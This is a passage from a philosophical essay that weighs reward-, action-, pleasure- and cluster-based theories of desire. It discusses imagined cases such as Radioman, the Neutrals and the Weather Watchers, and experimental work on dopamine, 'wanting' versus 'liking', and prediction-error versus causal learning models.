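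Schroeder credits versions of this criticism to three philosophers. Michael Bratman published his in 1990, in response to Dretske's theory. Andrew Brook (2006), in *Desire, Reward, Feeling*, and Noa Latham, in *Three Compatible Theories of Desire*, commented on Schroeder's book in a symposium in the Canadian journal Dialogue. Latham's title raises the question of how far the theories conflict. If Schroeder is right about the human brain, the same states drive learning, lead to action and cause pleasure in human beings, so each theory picks out roughly the same human desires. The theories do conflict about creatures in which some of these effects occur without the others.

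Schroeder sees two ways to defend a learning-based theory of desire. A defender can deny that people can know, in advance of any science, what a desire must be like. Or a defender can accept that they can, but say they know that desire is best treated as a natural kind, which might lack the features most commonly associated with it.

If he takes the first way, he can disregard intuitions about the Unconditionable. But he relies on intuitions himself when he argues, against action theorists, that a mathematician can want pi to be rational and, against pleasure theorists, that a depressed man may care about his wife as much as ever. He could answer that judgements about actual people help to identify the states that scientists should study, while judgements about imaginary species do not. That distinction would be principled, and it would let him set aside both of Sinhababu's species. It would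 be less use against a case like Helen's, because she, like the mathematician, is an imaginary human being with recognisably human concerns.

If Schroeder takes the second way, he has to show that people understand desire as a natural kind, which Sinhababu designed his cases to test. Schroeder can question whether readers have absorbed the premise about human reward signals. But if they have and still say that the Unconditionable want things, he can't claim their support for the view that desire might lack its familiar features while something else might have them all.

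### Goldman's objection

Goldman's *What desires are, and are not* criticizes the later version of the theory, in *In Praise of Desire*. Like Sinhababu, Goldman argues that Arpaly and Schroeder have given neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition for desire. Goldman's own cluster theory easily fits Sinhababu's verdicts, because the Unconditionable have most of the features typical of desire and the Creatures of Habit have hardly any.

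Goldman also argues that the reward theory explains less than a cluster theory does. This might be true because a cluster theory lets us predict more from a desire alone. If somebody wants tea, we can expect most of the usual signs, such as trips to the kettle and pleasure in the first sip. The reward theory implies only that tea contributes to her learning signal. To predict anything else, we have to add facts about how that signal affects the rest of her brain.

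Schroeder can reply that those extra facts make his explanation a good one. A common cause in the brain would explain why the familiar effects so often occur together, which a cluster theorist who merely lists them has not explained. But Goldman can accept that the neuroscience explains why the features cluster in human beings. They also cluster in the Unconditionable, so something else must make them cluster there, and a theory that applies only to creatures with reward learning can't identify it.

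## Imagined creatures that act without pleasure, or feel pleasure without acting

The Unconditionable cannot learn from reward, but they still pursue things and enjoy getting them. Philosophers who define desire by its familiar effects can therefore agree that the Unconditionable want things, without settling whether pursuit or enjoyment matters more. To settle that, these philosophers have imagined people and creatures with only one of the two.

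### A man who turns on radios

In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn introduced Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. Radioman isn't hoping to hear music or the news, and he sees nothing good in a radio being on. In Atheist Ethicist's (2018) version, he denies wanting the radio on and even hopes there are no radios nearby, so that he won't turn one on. The blogger contrasts him with Radiowoman, who also turns on any radio near her, but because she sees something good in having it on.

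If Radioman doesn't want the radios on, a disposition to act is not sufficient for desire, but it is less clear what he is missing. Evaluative theorists, who think that to desire something is to see it as good, say he lacks Radiowoman's favourable view of the radio. Declan Smithies and Jeremy Weiss say he is not disposed to feel attracted to turning radios on, and they use the case to argue that desires give people reasons to act only because desires are dispositions to have such feelings. In a post about habits and Tourette syndrome, Atheist Ethicist suggests that people with tics attach no importance to what they are disposed to do, and that a desire is the cause of a disposition to act, not the disposition itself.

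Radioman lacks the favourable view, the attraction and the sense of importance, so his case can't show which of them desire requires. This gives some support to Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker's view, summarised in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 23* (2018), that Radioman supports evaluative theories less than philosophers usually believe.

An action theorist can also ask how much Radioman will do to turn a radio on. Suppose his hand shoots out whenever a radio is within reach, but he ignores a radio behind a locked door even though he has the key. His disposition is then much like a stutter, which action theorists already exclude. Now suppose he unlocks the door, buys batteries and borrows a ladder to reach a radio on a high shelf. This Radioman meets the action theorist's definition, but it is no longer obvious that he doesn't want the radios on. A neighbour who lent him the ladder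 would assume that he did. He may insist that he would rather be rid of the disposition, but many smokers who want cigarettes say the same about smoking.

The comparison with smokers is imperfect because a smoker feels a craving and enjoys the first puff, while Radioman does neither. To test whether this difference matters, we need a case of someone who feels as little as Radioman but whose actions have a point.

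### A father who feels no fear

Sinhababu imagines Neutrals, creatures who never feel pleasure or displeasure but are otherwise exactly like human beings. A Neutral father sees his baby about to crawl into a busy street and rushes to pick it up. His attention is fixed on the baby, and he sees and hears what a human father would, but he feels no fear. If he later imagines what might have happened, he feels no horror. Neutrals laugh and cry when human beings would, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from us, but they don't feel the pleasure of laughter or the sadness that normally goes with crying.

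Sinhababu thinks the state that moves the Neutral father to act is not a desire, because desires have to involve certain feelings. Many of the people he polled disagreed or felt torn. In 2005 a commenter called Jonathan said he was not at all reluctant to credit Neutrals with desires, and asked Sinhababu whether there was any argument for denying that they have them.

Sinhababu admitted that this reply worried him, because he had meant the case as a test of intuition. In response, he said that many philosophers, most notably Kant, have thought that humans have two kinds of motive, desires connected with pleasure and motives that come from reason. Sinhababu designed the Neutrals to separate the two. He also said that people describe someone who seems to have no emotions as acting "dispassionately", and that the Neutrals are the extreme case of this.

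Neither consideration is very persuasive. Kant's second kind of motive may describe what moves a Neutral to keep a promise, but a Neutral who takes a third biscuit isn't obeying reason, and "desire" seems the natural word for his motive. A judge who decides a case dispassionately may still very much want to reach the right verdict.

The Neutral father also helps to explain Radioman. Both act without pleasure, but the father presumably thinks his baby's safety is important, and rescuing the baby fits with everything else he does as a parent. If someone accepts that the father wants to save his baby but denies that Radioman wants the radios on, Radioman's lack of feeling can't be the only basis for the denial. Part of the explanation must be that Radioman has no reason for what he does.

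Another commenter doubted that Neutrals could exist. He thought feeling is part of the ability to think, so a creature without it might laugh and cry on cue for a while, like a programmed robot, but its lack of feeling would eventually show. This may be true of creatures with human brains, but Sinhababu only needs it to be possible for some other mechanism to play the role that feelings play in human thought. Still, readers who can't imagine such a mechanism may think of the father as a little afraid without realizing it, and that may be part of why they judge that he wants to save the baby.

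### Beings that only watch the weather

Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) describes the opposite case. The Weather Watchers are rooted to the ground and incapable of any behaviour. They have thoughts, sensations, beliefs and emotions, and they spend their lives observing the weather and other natural events. What they see can delight them, frustrate them or make them wistful. Strawson says they have desires about the weather although they aren't disposed to behave in any way.

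He still thinks that every desire must be able to combine with some belief to produce a disposition to act. But a man who is certain that he can't affect the weather is not disposed to do anything about it now, however much he wants rain.

Michael Smith defended the action-based theory against this example. On his theory, a Weather Watcher may be disposed to do whatever it believes would bring rain, even if it never comes to believe that anything would. Strawson distinguishes being disposed to act from being disposed to *become* disposed to act. According to *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan 2007), Smith treats that distinction as a quibble in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998).

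Strawson answered his critics in the same issue of the journal, in *Replies to Noam Chomsky, Pierre Jacob, Michael Smith, and Paul Snowdon* (1998). His book had already explained why he thought the distinction mattered. If a disposition could depend on any condition at all, everything would be disposed to do everything. The table in front of him would walk if its subatomic particles were suitably rearranged, but that doesn't give it a disposition to walk. Similarly, a woman who could learn French isn't yet disposed to speak it.

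In his dissertation, Sinhababu replies that we only need to be stricter about what can trigger a disposition. Acquiring a belief about how to get something is a reasonable trigger, unlike having one's particles rearranged into a person. This seems right about ordinary cases. If a woman sitting in the dark learns which switch works the lamp, she flicks it at once. It would be odd to say that in learning about the switch she also acquired a new disposition towards light.

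This is harder to apply to creatures that have never been able to move. A paralysed man who believes that raising his arm would bring a nurse may try to raise it and fail, but it isn't clear what would count as trying for a Weather Watcher. Sinhababu agrees that Weather Watchers have desires if they would try to act once they believed that it would help. If no belief could ever move them to try, he thinks they have no desires, no matter how much a sunny morning delights them.

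Sinhababu treats another of Strawson's inventions, the Aldebaranians, in the same way. They have beliefs and sensations, and they also have "M states", which combine with their beliefs to make them move as if they had goals. But they have no feelings of any kind. Sinhababu first supposes that this is only because they can't imagine anything and their expectations are always correct, so nothing surprises or disappoints them. If they would feel pleasure and displeasure once they could imagine things or be surprised, he counts their M states as desires, but not if nothing could make them feel anything.

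Strawson's opinion of the Aldebaranians isn't firm, and his readers disagree about which way he leans. But he clearly thinks that desire is linked more closely to pleasure than to action. He says that a Weather Watcher philosopher with no idea of action could have the same concept of desire that people have. Sinhababu agrees that this philosopher could think about desire, but argues that the philosopher might be thinking about a state that is essentially connected with action without knowing it, just as people could think about water long before they knew its chemistry.

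Döring and Eker deny that the Weather Watchers have desires. Anyone who agrees needs another name for a Weather Watcher's longing for the clouds to part, perhaps "wish". People often talk of wishing for things they can't affect, but they also say they want it to stay dry on Saturday, and they don't seem to be misusing "want".

### Taking away the pleasure as well

In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley accepts that the Weather Watchers want things and that a disposition to act is therefore not the core of wanting. But he sees no reason to think pleasure is the core instead. Strawson warns philosophers not to assume that what is true of human desire is true of all desire, and Roughley thinks Strawson makes this mistake himself about pleasure. If we can imagine beings that want things without being moved to act, Roughley argues, we should also be able to imagine beings that want things without feeling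 pleasure.

Roughley describes the Disaffected Weather Watchers, which have also lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and note when it meets them. He thinks they still have the core of wanting, the attitude someone expresses by saying "Let it be the case that it rains". He takes this idea from Anthony Kenny (1963). On his view, action and pleasure are the main symptoms of wanting in human beings. Other symptoms include talking about what one wants, finding out whether it has happened, noticing anything associated with it and daydreaming about it. A creature could want things without any of these symptoms, but it would still need beliefs, because it has to understand what it is for something to be the case.

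Roughley concedes that people might not call this attitude "wanting" in the everyday sense, since they often have feelings in mind when they use the word. But he points out that they don't always. If a professor asks the cleaners at her door what they want, they may answer that they want to empty her bin. They don't mean that they are looking forward to it or that the thought of the full bin makes them unhappy.

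The cleaners are a good example of wanting without pleasure, but they are about to empty the bin, whereas the Disaffected Weather Watchers neither do nor feel anything. It is hard to see what makes their standard a desire for rain. If one of them had sorted days so that the dry ones met its standard instead of the rainy ones, nothing else in its life would have been different. It might just as well be recording the weather. Roughley could insist that wanting rain differs from merely classifying days as rainy, but if wanting rain affects neither action nor feeling, he has little with which to explain the difference. Perhaps, then, a creature can lack either pleasure or action and still want things, but it cannot lack both.

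### The Listful

In his reply to Sinhababu, Jonathan imagined a species of his own, the Listful. They have states called "schmesires", which feel just like human desires. Most of their children schmesire sweets, and most adults schmesire that their children do well. They are usually happy when they get what they schmesire, and they like thinking about it. But they are no more likely to pursue something they schmesire than something they don't, or even its opposite.

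Unlike the Weather Watchers, who are stuck in the ground, the Listful can move, so inability doesn't explain why they do nothing. A Listful girl could see a bowl of sweets beside her, know that she only had to reach out to get one, and enjoy the thought of eating it. She would still be no more likely to take a sweet than to push the bowl away, though she would be delighted if someone put one in her mouth.

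Sinhababu thinks it is fairly clear that the Listful have no desires, and he accepts that the Neutrals are the harder case. This admission damages pleasure-based theories, because if pleasure were all that mattered, the Listful would clearly want things and the Neutrals clearly wouldn't.

A pleasure theorist could answer that the Listful do have desires but are extremely irrational. Todd, another commenter on the same post, suggested that a person who was irrational enough about means and ends might want something more than anything else, believe she knew the best way to get it, and still not act. If so, desire leads to action only when combined with rationality, and rationality may be all that the Listful lack.

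Sinhababu did not want to add rationality as a third cause of action alongside desire and belief. When someone acts against her better judgement, he says, the desire she acts on is the stronger one. When a depressed person fails to act, perhaps the depression stops her desires from becoming occurrent. Neither explanation fits the girl with the sweets, because she has no stronger desire to leave them alone, and her schmesire is active enough to give her pleasure. But Todd's explanation doesn't fit her well either. People who fail to pursue what they want usually pursue it on other occasions, or at least feel annoyed with themselves, whereas nothing in the story suggests that a schmesire has ever motivated anyone to do anything.

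Roughley gives human examples of pleasure without desire. The sight of a baby's proportions gives most people a warm feeling, but it needn't make them want a baby, or even want to keep looking. People may also be capable of enjoying experiences available only on Alpha Centauri, yet they don't want those experiences because they have no idea what they are. A pleasure theorist can handle both examples by saying that desire requires pleasure in the thought that something is so. The Listful are a harder case because they have that kind of pleasure.

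### Wanting a child to pass without help

Some ordinary desires also seem to have no connection with action. A mother may want her daughter to pass an exam on her own. If wanting this disposes her to bring it about, she seems to be disposed to interfere, and interfering would spoil what she wants. In Roughley's example, a mother wants her child to apologise without being told to. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, calls such desires "self-passive". He argues that they pose no problem for the action-based theory once we consider exactly what these people want, the contexts in which others ascribe such desires to them, and what the theory claims.

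The mother wants her daughter to manage "on her own", but she may still be disposed to help in many ways. She would object to whispered answers, but probably not to a good breakfast and a lift to school. Her desire can also make her hold back. If she catches herself correcting her daughter's practice essay, she may put down the pen because she wants the girl to manage alone.

In a stricter version of the example, the mother wants her daughter to pass without her mother contributing anything, even breakfast. But the theory doesn't imply that the mother will interfere, because she doesn't believe that interfering would bring about what she wants. Sinhababu answers the committee example in the same way.

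Milligan thinks there are desires without dispositions to act. He concentrates on desires for things that no action could bring about, which he calls helpless. For example, people may want something to have happened in the past, or want the universe to be made in a certain way. Some helpless desires are very serious. A bereaved man's desire to have his wife back will probably lead him to do many things, but none that could bring her back. Other helpless desires seem so whimsical that an action theorist might deny that they are desires.

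To show that even a whimsical desire can be genuine, Milligan imagines a man whose best friend has spent years on a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is just H2O. The man wants his friend to be right, so once he understands the paper, he wants Torter to be H2O, although he has no other interest in the matter. His desire has what Milligan calls a "borrowed seriousness". The man cannot change what Torter is made of, and he may not even feel frustrated by that.

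However, the man wants Torter to be H2O only because he cares about his friend, and caring about his friend disposes him to act, for example by reading drafts and defending the paper at parties. Action-based theories could treat his concern for the friend as the intrinsic desire and his desire about Torter as derived from it. The example would be more of a problem for them if he wanted Torter to be H2O for its own sake.

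Milligan also proposes a stricter rule about triggers than Strawson's. A person isn't already disposed to do something if they would do it only after changing their mind about what is desirable, or about which actions would achieve what they want. Without such a rule, Milligan argues, we would have to say that Gandhi was disposed to commit serial murder, because he would have tried to if he had come to think it desirable. The difference matters in ethics because someone with a murderous disposition is corrupt, whereas someone who could merely acquire one is at worst morally weak.

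The Gandhi example supports only the part of Milligan's rule about what is desirable. Suppose that Jack the Ripper is in a cell and believes that nothing he can do will get him another victim. Then he notices a loose bar and starts working it free. He has changed his mind only about which actions would achieve what he wants. By Milligan's rule, he was not disposed to work at the bar for this purpose until he noticed that it was loose. But his jailers would not say that he had been merely morally weak until then. He was just as murderous all along, and action theorists identify desire with this kind of disposition.

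### Absent-minded pursuit

Sinhababu illustrates desire's effect on attention with a hungry man who sees a coconut cream pie in his kitchen. He notices the cream and the toasted flakes of coconut, but not the pattern on the linoleum or the hum of the refrigerator. To test whether desire *has* to direct attention, Sinhababu imagines the Absent-Minded, creatures whose minds are usually elsewhere. One of them might go out, buy a pie and carry it home while thinking about chess. When something makes them concentrate on what they are pursuing, they have the same experiences as people.

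Sinhababu judges that the Absent-Minded have desires, so he classes desire's effect on attention as contingent, though he admits that he finds their inner lives hard to imagine. The more closely people attend to something, the more vividly they perceive or imagine it, which adds to their pleasure. Creatures that never attended to what they wanted might therefore lose most of that pleasure. Sinhababu lets the Absent-Minded concentrate occasionally so that they keep the pleasure without an automatic connection between desire and attention.

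His verdict is easy to accept because people are often like this. A woman may spend the whole drive to her sister's house planning a speech, yet she is driving there because she wants to see her sister. She would probably notice, though, if the road were closed. It is less clear what to say about a creature whose attention never turned to what it wanted, even when something was about to go wrong.

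### Why the verdicts divide

The table compares the theories on each case. The cluster theory is the simple version from earlier, which requires any three of four features, namely readiness to act, pleasure, attention and a belief that the thing is good. The creatures are assumed to resemble human beings in every respect that their inventor doesn't rule out, with one exception. Where the story leaves open whether they learn from reward, the entry in the last column is "depends".

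| Case | Action-based theory | Pleasure-based theory | Sinhababu's 2008 theory | Cluster theory with a threshold of three | Reward theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radioman, if he would do whatever it took | Desire | No desire | No desire | No desire | No desire |
| Neutrals | Desire | No desire | No desire | Desire | Desire |
| Weather Watchers that would try to act if they thought it would help | Desire | Desire | Desire | Desire | Depends |
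| Weather Watchers that would never try | No desire | Desire | No desire | Desire | Depends |
| Disaffected Weather Watchers | No desire | No desire | No desire | No desire | Depends |
| Listful | No desire | Desire | No desire | Desire | Depends |
| Mother who wants her daughter to pass unaided | Desire | Desire | Desire | Desire | Desire |
| Absent-Minded | Desire | Desire | Desire | Desire | Desire |

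Radioman's entry under the reward theory assumes that turning on a radio contributes nothing to his learning signal.

A cluster theorist can explain why people feel torn about the Neutrals. If a desire is a state with enough of the typical features, a creature that lacks one of the most important ones should be a borderline case. But then people should also feel torn about the Listful, and Sinhababu didn't. A cluster theorist could explain the difference by giving action more weight than pleasure, but one philosopher's opinion is not much reason to do so.

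Another possible explanation is Sinhababu's suggestion that "desire" expresses two concepts. People who say that the Neutrals have desires may have the broader concept in mind, which requires only a push towards action, and people who deny it may have the narrower one in mind. Roughley points out two uses of "really want" that fit this idea. People may say that a man didn't really want a promotion if getting it gives him no pleasure, or that he doesn't really want one if he won't do what it takes to get it. But Roughley doesn't think they mean this literally. The man who won't make the effort may still want the promotion a little, and the man who was disappointed by it did want it beforehand.

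Ordinary sentences also give some evidence against two concepts of desire. "The fisherman and the cashier both went to the bank" sounds like a joke if he went to the river and she went to work, because "bank" has two meanings. "Nora and the Neutral both want tea" doesn't sound like a joke. This test can miss closely related meanings, so it doesn't rule out Sinhababu's suggestion, but it means he needs better evidence.

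Another response is to doubt that imagined cases show what "desire" means. Atheist Ethicist argues that an imagined case may only lead people to change a word's meaning, because nobody has yet had to decide how to apply the word to it. People can then choose whichever definition is easier to use or draws attention to the distinctions that matter. Habits, by contrast, are real and familiar, so people's use of "desire" already takes them into account. Nobody calls a habit a desire, and this is evidence about what the word means.

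This would explain why people agree about the mother and the absent-minded driver but not about the Neutrals. It also suggests that the cases deserve different weight. Tics and habits are good evidence that a disposition to act isn't always a desire, and the mother is good evidence that people can want things they don't intend to bring about. The Neutrals are much weaker evidence that desire requires pleasure. But a critic of Schroeder who dismisses the Neutrals because they are imaginary will find it hard to rely on the Unconditionable, since that case is imaginary too.

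## Experiments on dopamine, action and pleasure

Besides making arguments about words and imagined creatures, Schroeder claims that a single brain system causes both the actions and the pleasures that people associate with desire, and that this system's own function is learning. Laboratory work can test this claim. The system is the reward system, which works by releasing dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells use to signal to others. The reward system's dopamine cells lie in the midbrain, and their fibres run to the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain that helps to select and start movements. Most of the experiments concern one part of the striatum, the nucleus accumbens.

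If Schroeder is right, dopamine cells should respond to events as a learning signal would, and changes in dopamine should alter both what animals do and what they enjoy. The evidence about action is much better than the evidence about pleasure, and neuroscientists still disagree about what the dopamine signal means.

### Dopamine cells in monkeys that are learning

In 1992, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues published recordings from two awake monkeys. They lowered electrodes into the midbrain and identified dopamine cells by their long impulses (1.8 to 5 milliseconds) and slow resting rate (0.5 to 7 impulses a second). The monkeys learned to reach into a small box when it opened, and later to reach for a lever in response to a light to get a drop of juice. At first the cells fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys knew the task, the cells fired at the light and largely stopped responding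 to the juice.

Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, followed monkeys through individual episodes of learning and found that the responses of dopamine neurons changed as the monkeys' predictions did. A prediction error would change in the same way. The review *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* cites two dozen papers in support of the prediction-error interpretation.

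Recordings show when cells fire, but not whether the firing makes a monkey reach for the lever or enjoy the juice. They do raise a difficulty for the view that dopamine is pleasure. Berridge and Robinson (1998) point out in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* that it would be strange if a monkey stopped enjoying juice as soon as it learned what the light meant. But they add that some of the monkeys had performed the task 10,000 to 30,000 times, so it may have become a habit that gave them little pleasure. A burst of firing at the light may also prevent the cells from firing again when the juice arrives.

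### Rats that like sugar but will not eat

Removing dopamine is a better test of what dopamine causes. Rats that lose nearly all their dopamine can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food in front of them and starve unless fed through a tube. Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine cells and gave ten others an injection without the toxin. Of the 28, they reported results only for the 12 that refused all food throughout the first series of tests. On average, these rats had lost 90 per cent of the dopamine in the main part of the striatum and 74 per cent in the nucleus accumbens. Three had lost more than 99 per cent in both.

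To find out whether such rats still enjoyed sugar, the experimenters studied their faces. Babies make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, and rats react similarly. They stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and they gape and shake their heads at bitter quinine. The experimenters ran a millilitre of liquid into each rat's mouth over a minute, filmed the rat and counted its reactions in slow motion. This let them measure how a rat responded to sugar it would never have fetched for itself.

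The 12 rats reacted to sugar as positively as the healthy ones did, and more positively to a strong solution than to a weak one. They disliked quinine as much as the healthy rats did. The eight rats that had lost more than 98 per cent of the dopamine in the main part of the striatum showed more positive reactions to sugar than the healthy rats, an average of 5.9 against 3.3. In another experiment, the sedative diazepam made tastes more pleasant for rats without dopamine, as it does for normal rats.

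The experimenters also tested whether these reactions were only reflexes, since rats still make them after surgeons disconnect the brainstem from the rest of the brain. Rats with that injury can't learn to react differently to a taste. The experimenters gave eight of the dopamine-deprived rats and seven healthy ones a sweet drink they had never tasted, then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three pairings of the drink and the injection, both groups reacted with disgust to the drink, which they had liked at first. The higher parts of the brain must therefore still have been influencing the dopamine-deprived rats' reactions.

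Berridge and Robinson conclude that dopamine is necessary for "wanting" food but not for "liking" it. By "wanting" they mean incentive salience, a pull that dopamine gives to food, or to a sign of food, that attracts the animal's attention and makes it approach. An experiment that increased eating also supports this distinction. When experimenters stimulated a rat's hypothalamus with an electrode, the rat ate eagerly, but its face showed no more pleasure in the food than before, and if anything slightly more dislike.

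Schroeder can accept that rats enjoy sugar without dopamine, because on his theory dopamine is the normal cause of pleasure but need not be the only one. However, the rats also learned a new dislike without dopamine, which makes it harder to say that dopamine is for learning. Schroeder's best reply is that this was the wrong kind of learning to test his theory. The rats learned from illness, which he would count as a punishment, and they learned to dislike a taste, not to repeat an action that had brought a reward. A better test would be whether they could learn a new way to get food, but that would be hard to arrange because rats without dopamine don't try to get food at all.

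### Whether dopamine release is pleasure

Morillo (1990) identifies desires with episodes of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she first argues that desires explain actions in a way that isn't trivial, so a desire must be distinct from the action it explains. She then draws on neuroscience to argue that the releases of dopamine she identifies with pleasure also set off actions, together with beliefs, and that pleasure therefore does what desires do.

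When Morillo wrote, many neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure. The reward system is active when animals are enjoying themselves, and stimulating it with drugs or electrodes can cause pleasure. Roy Wise had argued that drugs that block dopamine take the pleasure out of food, sex and other rewards. According to Berridge and Robinson, he later withdrew the claim, but by then it was so popular that journalists were calling dopamine the brain's pleasure chemical.

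Schroeder agrees with Morillo about which cells matter, but he thinks the dopamine signal causes pleasure further along the brain's pathways. An experiment could decide between their views if it separated dopamine release from pleasure. If dopamine release is pleasure, in the way that water is H2O, neither can occur without the other. But if dopamine only causes pleasure, a drug that acts further along the pathways might produce pleasure without any dopamine, and damage there might prevent pleasure while dopamine cells keep firing normally.

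The evidence counts strongly against Morillo. Some drugs that cause pleasure don't act through the reward system, and the dopamine-deprived rats still seemed to enjoy sugar. She could reply that the little dopamine they had left was enough. But then a rat with 1 per cent of its dopamine should have felt much less pleasure than a healthy one, and the three most severely affected rats showed no loss of pleasure, though three is a small number.

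She could also deny that a rat's facial expressions show pleasure. Berridge and Robinson put "liking" in quotation marks and say that it need not be conscious. This is a serious point for Schroeder too, because he thinks all pleasure is conscious. Carruthers thinks some pleasure can be unconscious, and gives the example of gut signals that carry information about sugar and fat to the brain. He could count the rats' reactions as pleasure whether or not the animals felt anything. Evidence from humans helps, since people who have taken drugs that block dopamine still report enjoying things.

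Even if Morillo is wrong, Schroeder may be too. His view requires dopamine to cause pleasure in ordinary life, but in experiments on taste it doesn't seem to. Rats don't react more positively to sugar when given drugs that increase dopamine's effects, or less positively when given drugs that block it. Morphine does make sugar more pleasant to them, but it acts mainly on a different chemical system. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) treats "liking", "wanting" and learning as three parts of reward that experimenters can separate. If each depends on a different mechanism, the brain doesn't contain the common cause that Schroeder is looking for.

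Sweetness is only one pleasure, though, and perhaps a fan's joy at her team's victory depends on dopamine in a way that the pleasure of tasting sugar doesn't. Berridge and Robinson list the euphoria caused by some dopamine-boosting drugs among the possible problems for their own theory. To support Schroeder, an experimenter would have to suppress only the dopamine signal when something good happens and show that this takes away the pleasure.

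### Katz's objections

In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Katz makes three criticisms of Schroeder's neuroscience, mainly about pleasure. He accepts that Schroeder's account of how dopamine helps to select actions is well supported, at least as a first approximation.

Katz objects first that the dopamine signal carries too many kinds of information to represent the satisfaction of desires. Dopamine cells respond to rewards, signs of future rewards, novelty and uncertainty. Katz also reports that 14 per cent of midbrain dopamine cells fire in response to unpleasant events such as pain, at least when the animal seems to have some chance of controlling them. He suggests that the signal has more to do with "behavioral opportunity or challenge" than with getting what one wants. A rat that has to escape a shock, for example, faces a challenge but is not getting what it wants.

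Later work supports him. In *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit*, Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2025) studied dopamine cells whose fibres run to the tail (the rear end) of the striatum. In male mice, these cells signalled prediction errors as the animals learned that a cue meant danger. Suppressing the signal impaired this learning, and boosting the signal improved it. The mice didn't need these cells to learn to connect a cue with a reward.

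Schroeder might welcome this result, because his theory of aversion requires a system for learning from punishment. But it means he can't identify the reward system simply as the brain's dopamine system, and has to say which dopamine cells belong to it.

Katz next disputes Schroeder's claim that pleasure occurs in the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the front of the brain. Schroeder calls this the dominant view, but Katz checked the scientific works Schroeder cites for it and found that none of them asserted it. Several other areas are also active in brain scans when people feel pleasure, and an area can be active because it regulates a feeling rather than produces it. Damage to the cingulate cortex can also make feelings unstable, and sometimes stronger, instead of removing them. If nobody knows where pleasure occurs, it is hard to show that dopamine reaches that place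 and causes pleasure.

Finally, Katz doubts that signals flow in one direction. Schroeder argues that pleasure has no more power to move people than sight or hearing has, because the brain area he assigns to it has no direct connection to the part of the striatum that controls movement. Katz replies that pleasure could influence action indirectly, through the lower part of the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. Signals also travel in loops from the cortex to the striatum and back. The pleasure of Nora's first sip of tea might then help cause her second sip, rather than being just a separate effect of whatever moves her to drink.

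Katz adds that some leading scientists, including Berridge, sometimes put pleasure before reinforcement, which reverses Schroeder's order. Carruthers, who treats pleasure as part of desire, also holds that pleasure is one of the causes of decisions.

### Prediction errors or causes

Schroeder's critics have mostly accepted that dopamine carries a prediction error, but some neuroscientists now doubt even that. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose that animals learn by looking back. When something important happens, such as the arrival of sugar, the brain works out which events come before it more often than they would by chance. On this view, dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning.

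Looking back can give a different answer from looking forward. Suppose a mouse hears a tone ten times and gets a drop of sugar water after each one, and also gets ten drops with no tone. Looking forward, the tone is a perfect sign of sugar, because sugar follows it 10 times out of 10. Looking back, the tone came before only 10 of the 20 drops, or half of them. Bayes' rule converts the second figure into the first:

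share of tones followed by sugar = share of drops preceded by a tone × number of drops ÷ number of tones

In the example this is 0.5 × 20 ÷ 10 = 1. An animal can therefore make predictions using only what it remembers.

Jeong and colleagues ran 11 tests to compare the two models. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice, using a sensor that glows when dopamine is present. The table gives five of the tests.

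| What the experimenters did | Prediction-error model | Causal model | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave sugar at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average | Response to sugar shrinks | Response to sugar grows | It grew in every mouse |
| Played a tone 3 seconds before sugar | Dopamine response to the tone and licking develop together | Dopamine response develops well before licking | It developed well before licking |
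| Lengthened the delay from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the tone shrinks | Little change | No significant change |
| Stopped giving sugar after the tone | Response to the tone disappears as the mice stop licking | Response remains | It remained long afterwards |
| Suppressed dopamine between the second of two cues and the sugar | Mice fail to learn | Mice learn, but more slowly | Every mouse learned |

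In the first and most striking result, the dopamine response to sugar grew with experience, even though the mice licked eagerly from the start. If the response reflected prediction error, it should have been largest for the first drops, because a mouse that has never had sugar in the apparatus can't be expecting it.

Jeong and colleagues admit that they can't rule out every version of the prediction-error model, because its supporters can make different assumptions about how animals represent time. They also measured dopamine in only one region, though they chose it because the evidence for prediction errors was strongest there. Their own theory also includes a kind of error about how often events occur.

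Other experimenters soon defended the older view. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian and colleagues gave mice rewards after a particular odour, and then added extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less when they smelled the odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different odour came before the extra rewards, neither changed. The causal model seems to predict a fall in both cases, because the original odour comes before a smaller share of the rewards.

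A prediction-error model can explain the difference if it includes what mice expect between odours. For example, an odour might raise a mouse's expectation of reward to 0.75. The error is then 0.75 if the mouse expected nothing beforehand, but only 0.5 if unannounced rewards had led it to expect 0.25 at any moment. Rewards that have their own odour raise this background expectation much less.

The dispute has continued. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests that mice may treat two odours that lead to the same reward as roughly equivalent. Almost every reward would then still follow an odour of the right sort, which would protect the original association and, according to the paper, makes the result compatible with the causal model. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* presents another problem for standard prediction-error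 models. When rewards are further apart, animals learn proportionally more from each one, so they need about the same total time to learn even if the number of rewards varies twentyfold. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* that learning depends on how much information a cue gives about when a reward will come, and find that dopamine release reflects this too.

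Schroeder is partly protected from these disputes because he leaves the exact mathematics of reward learning to scientists. But the causal model would be a bigger problem for him than a change of formula, because Jeong and colleagues also count punishments as events whose causes are worth learning. If dopamine marked both sugar and electric shocks as such events, the signal alone couldn't distinguish what a mouse wants from what it dreads.

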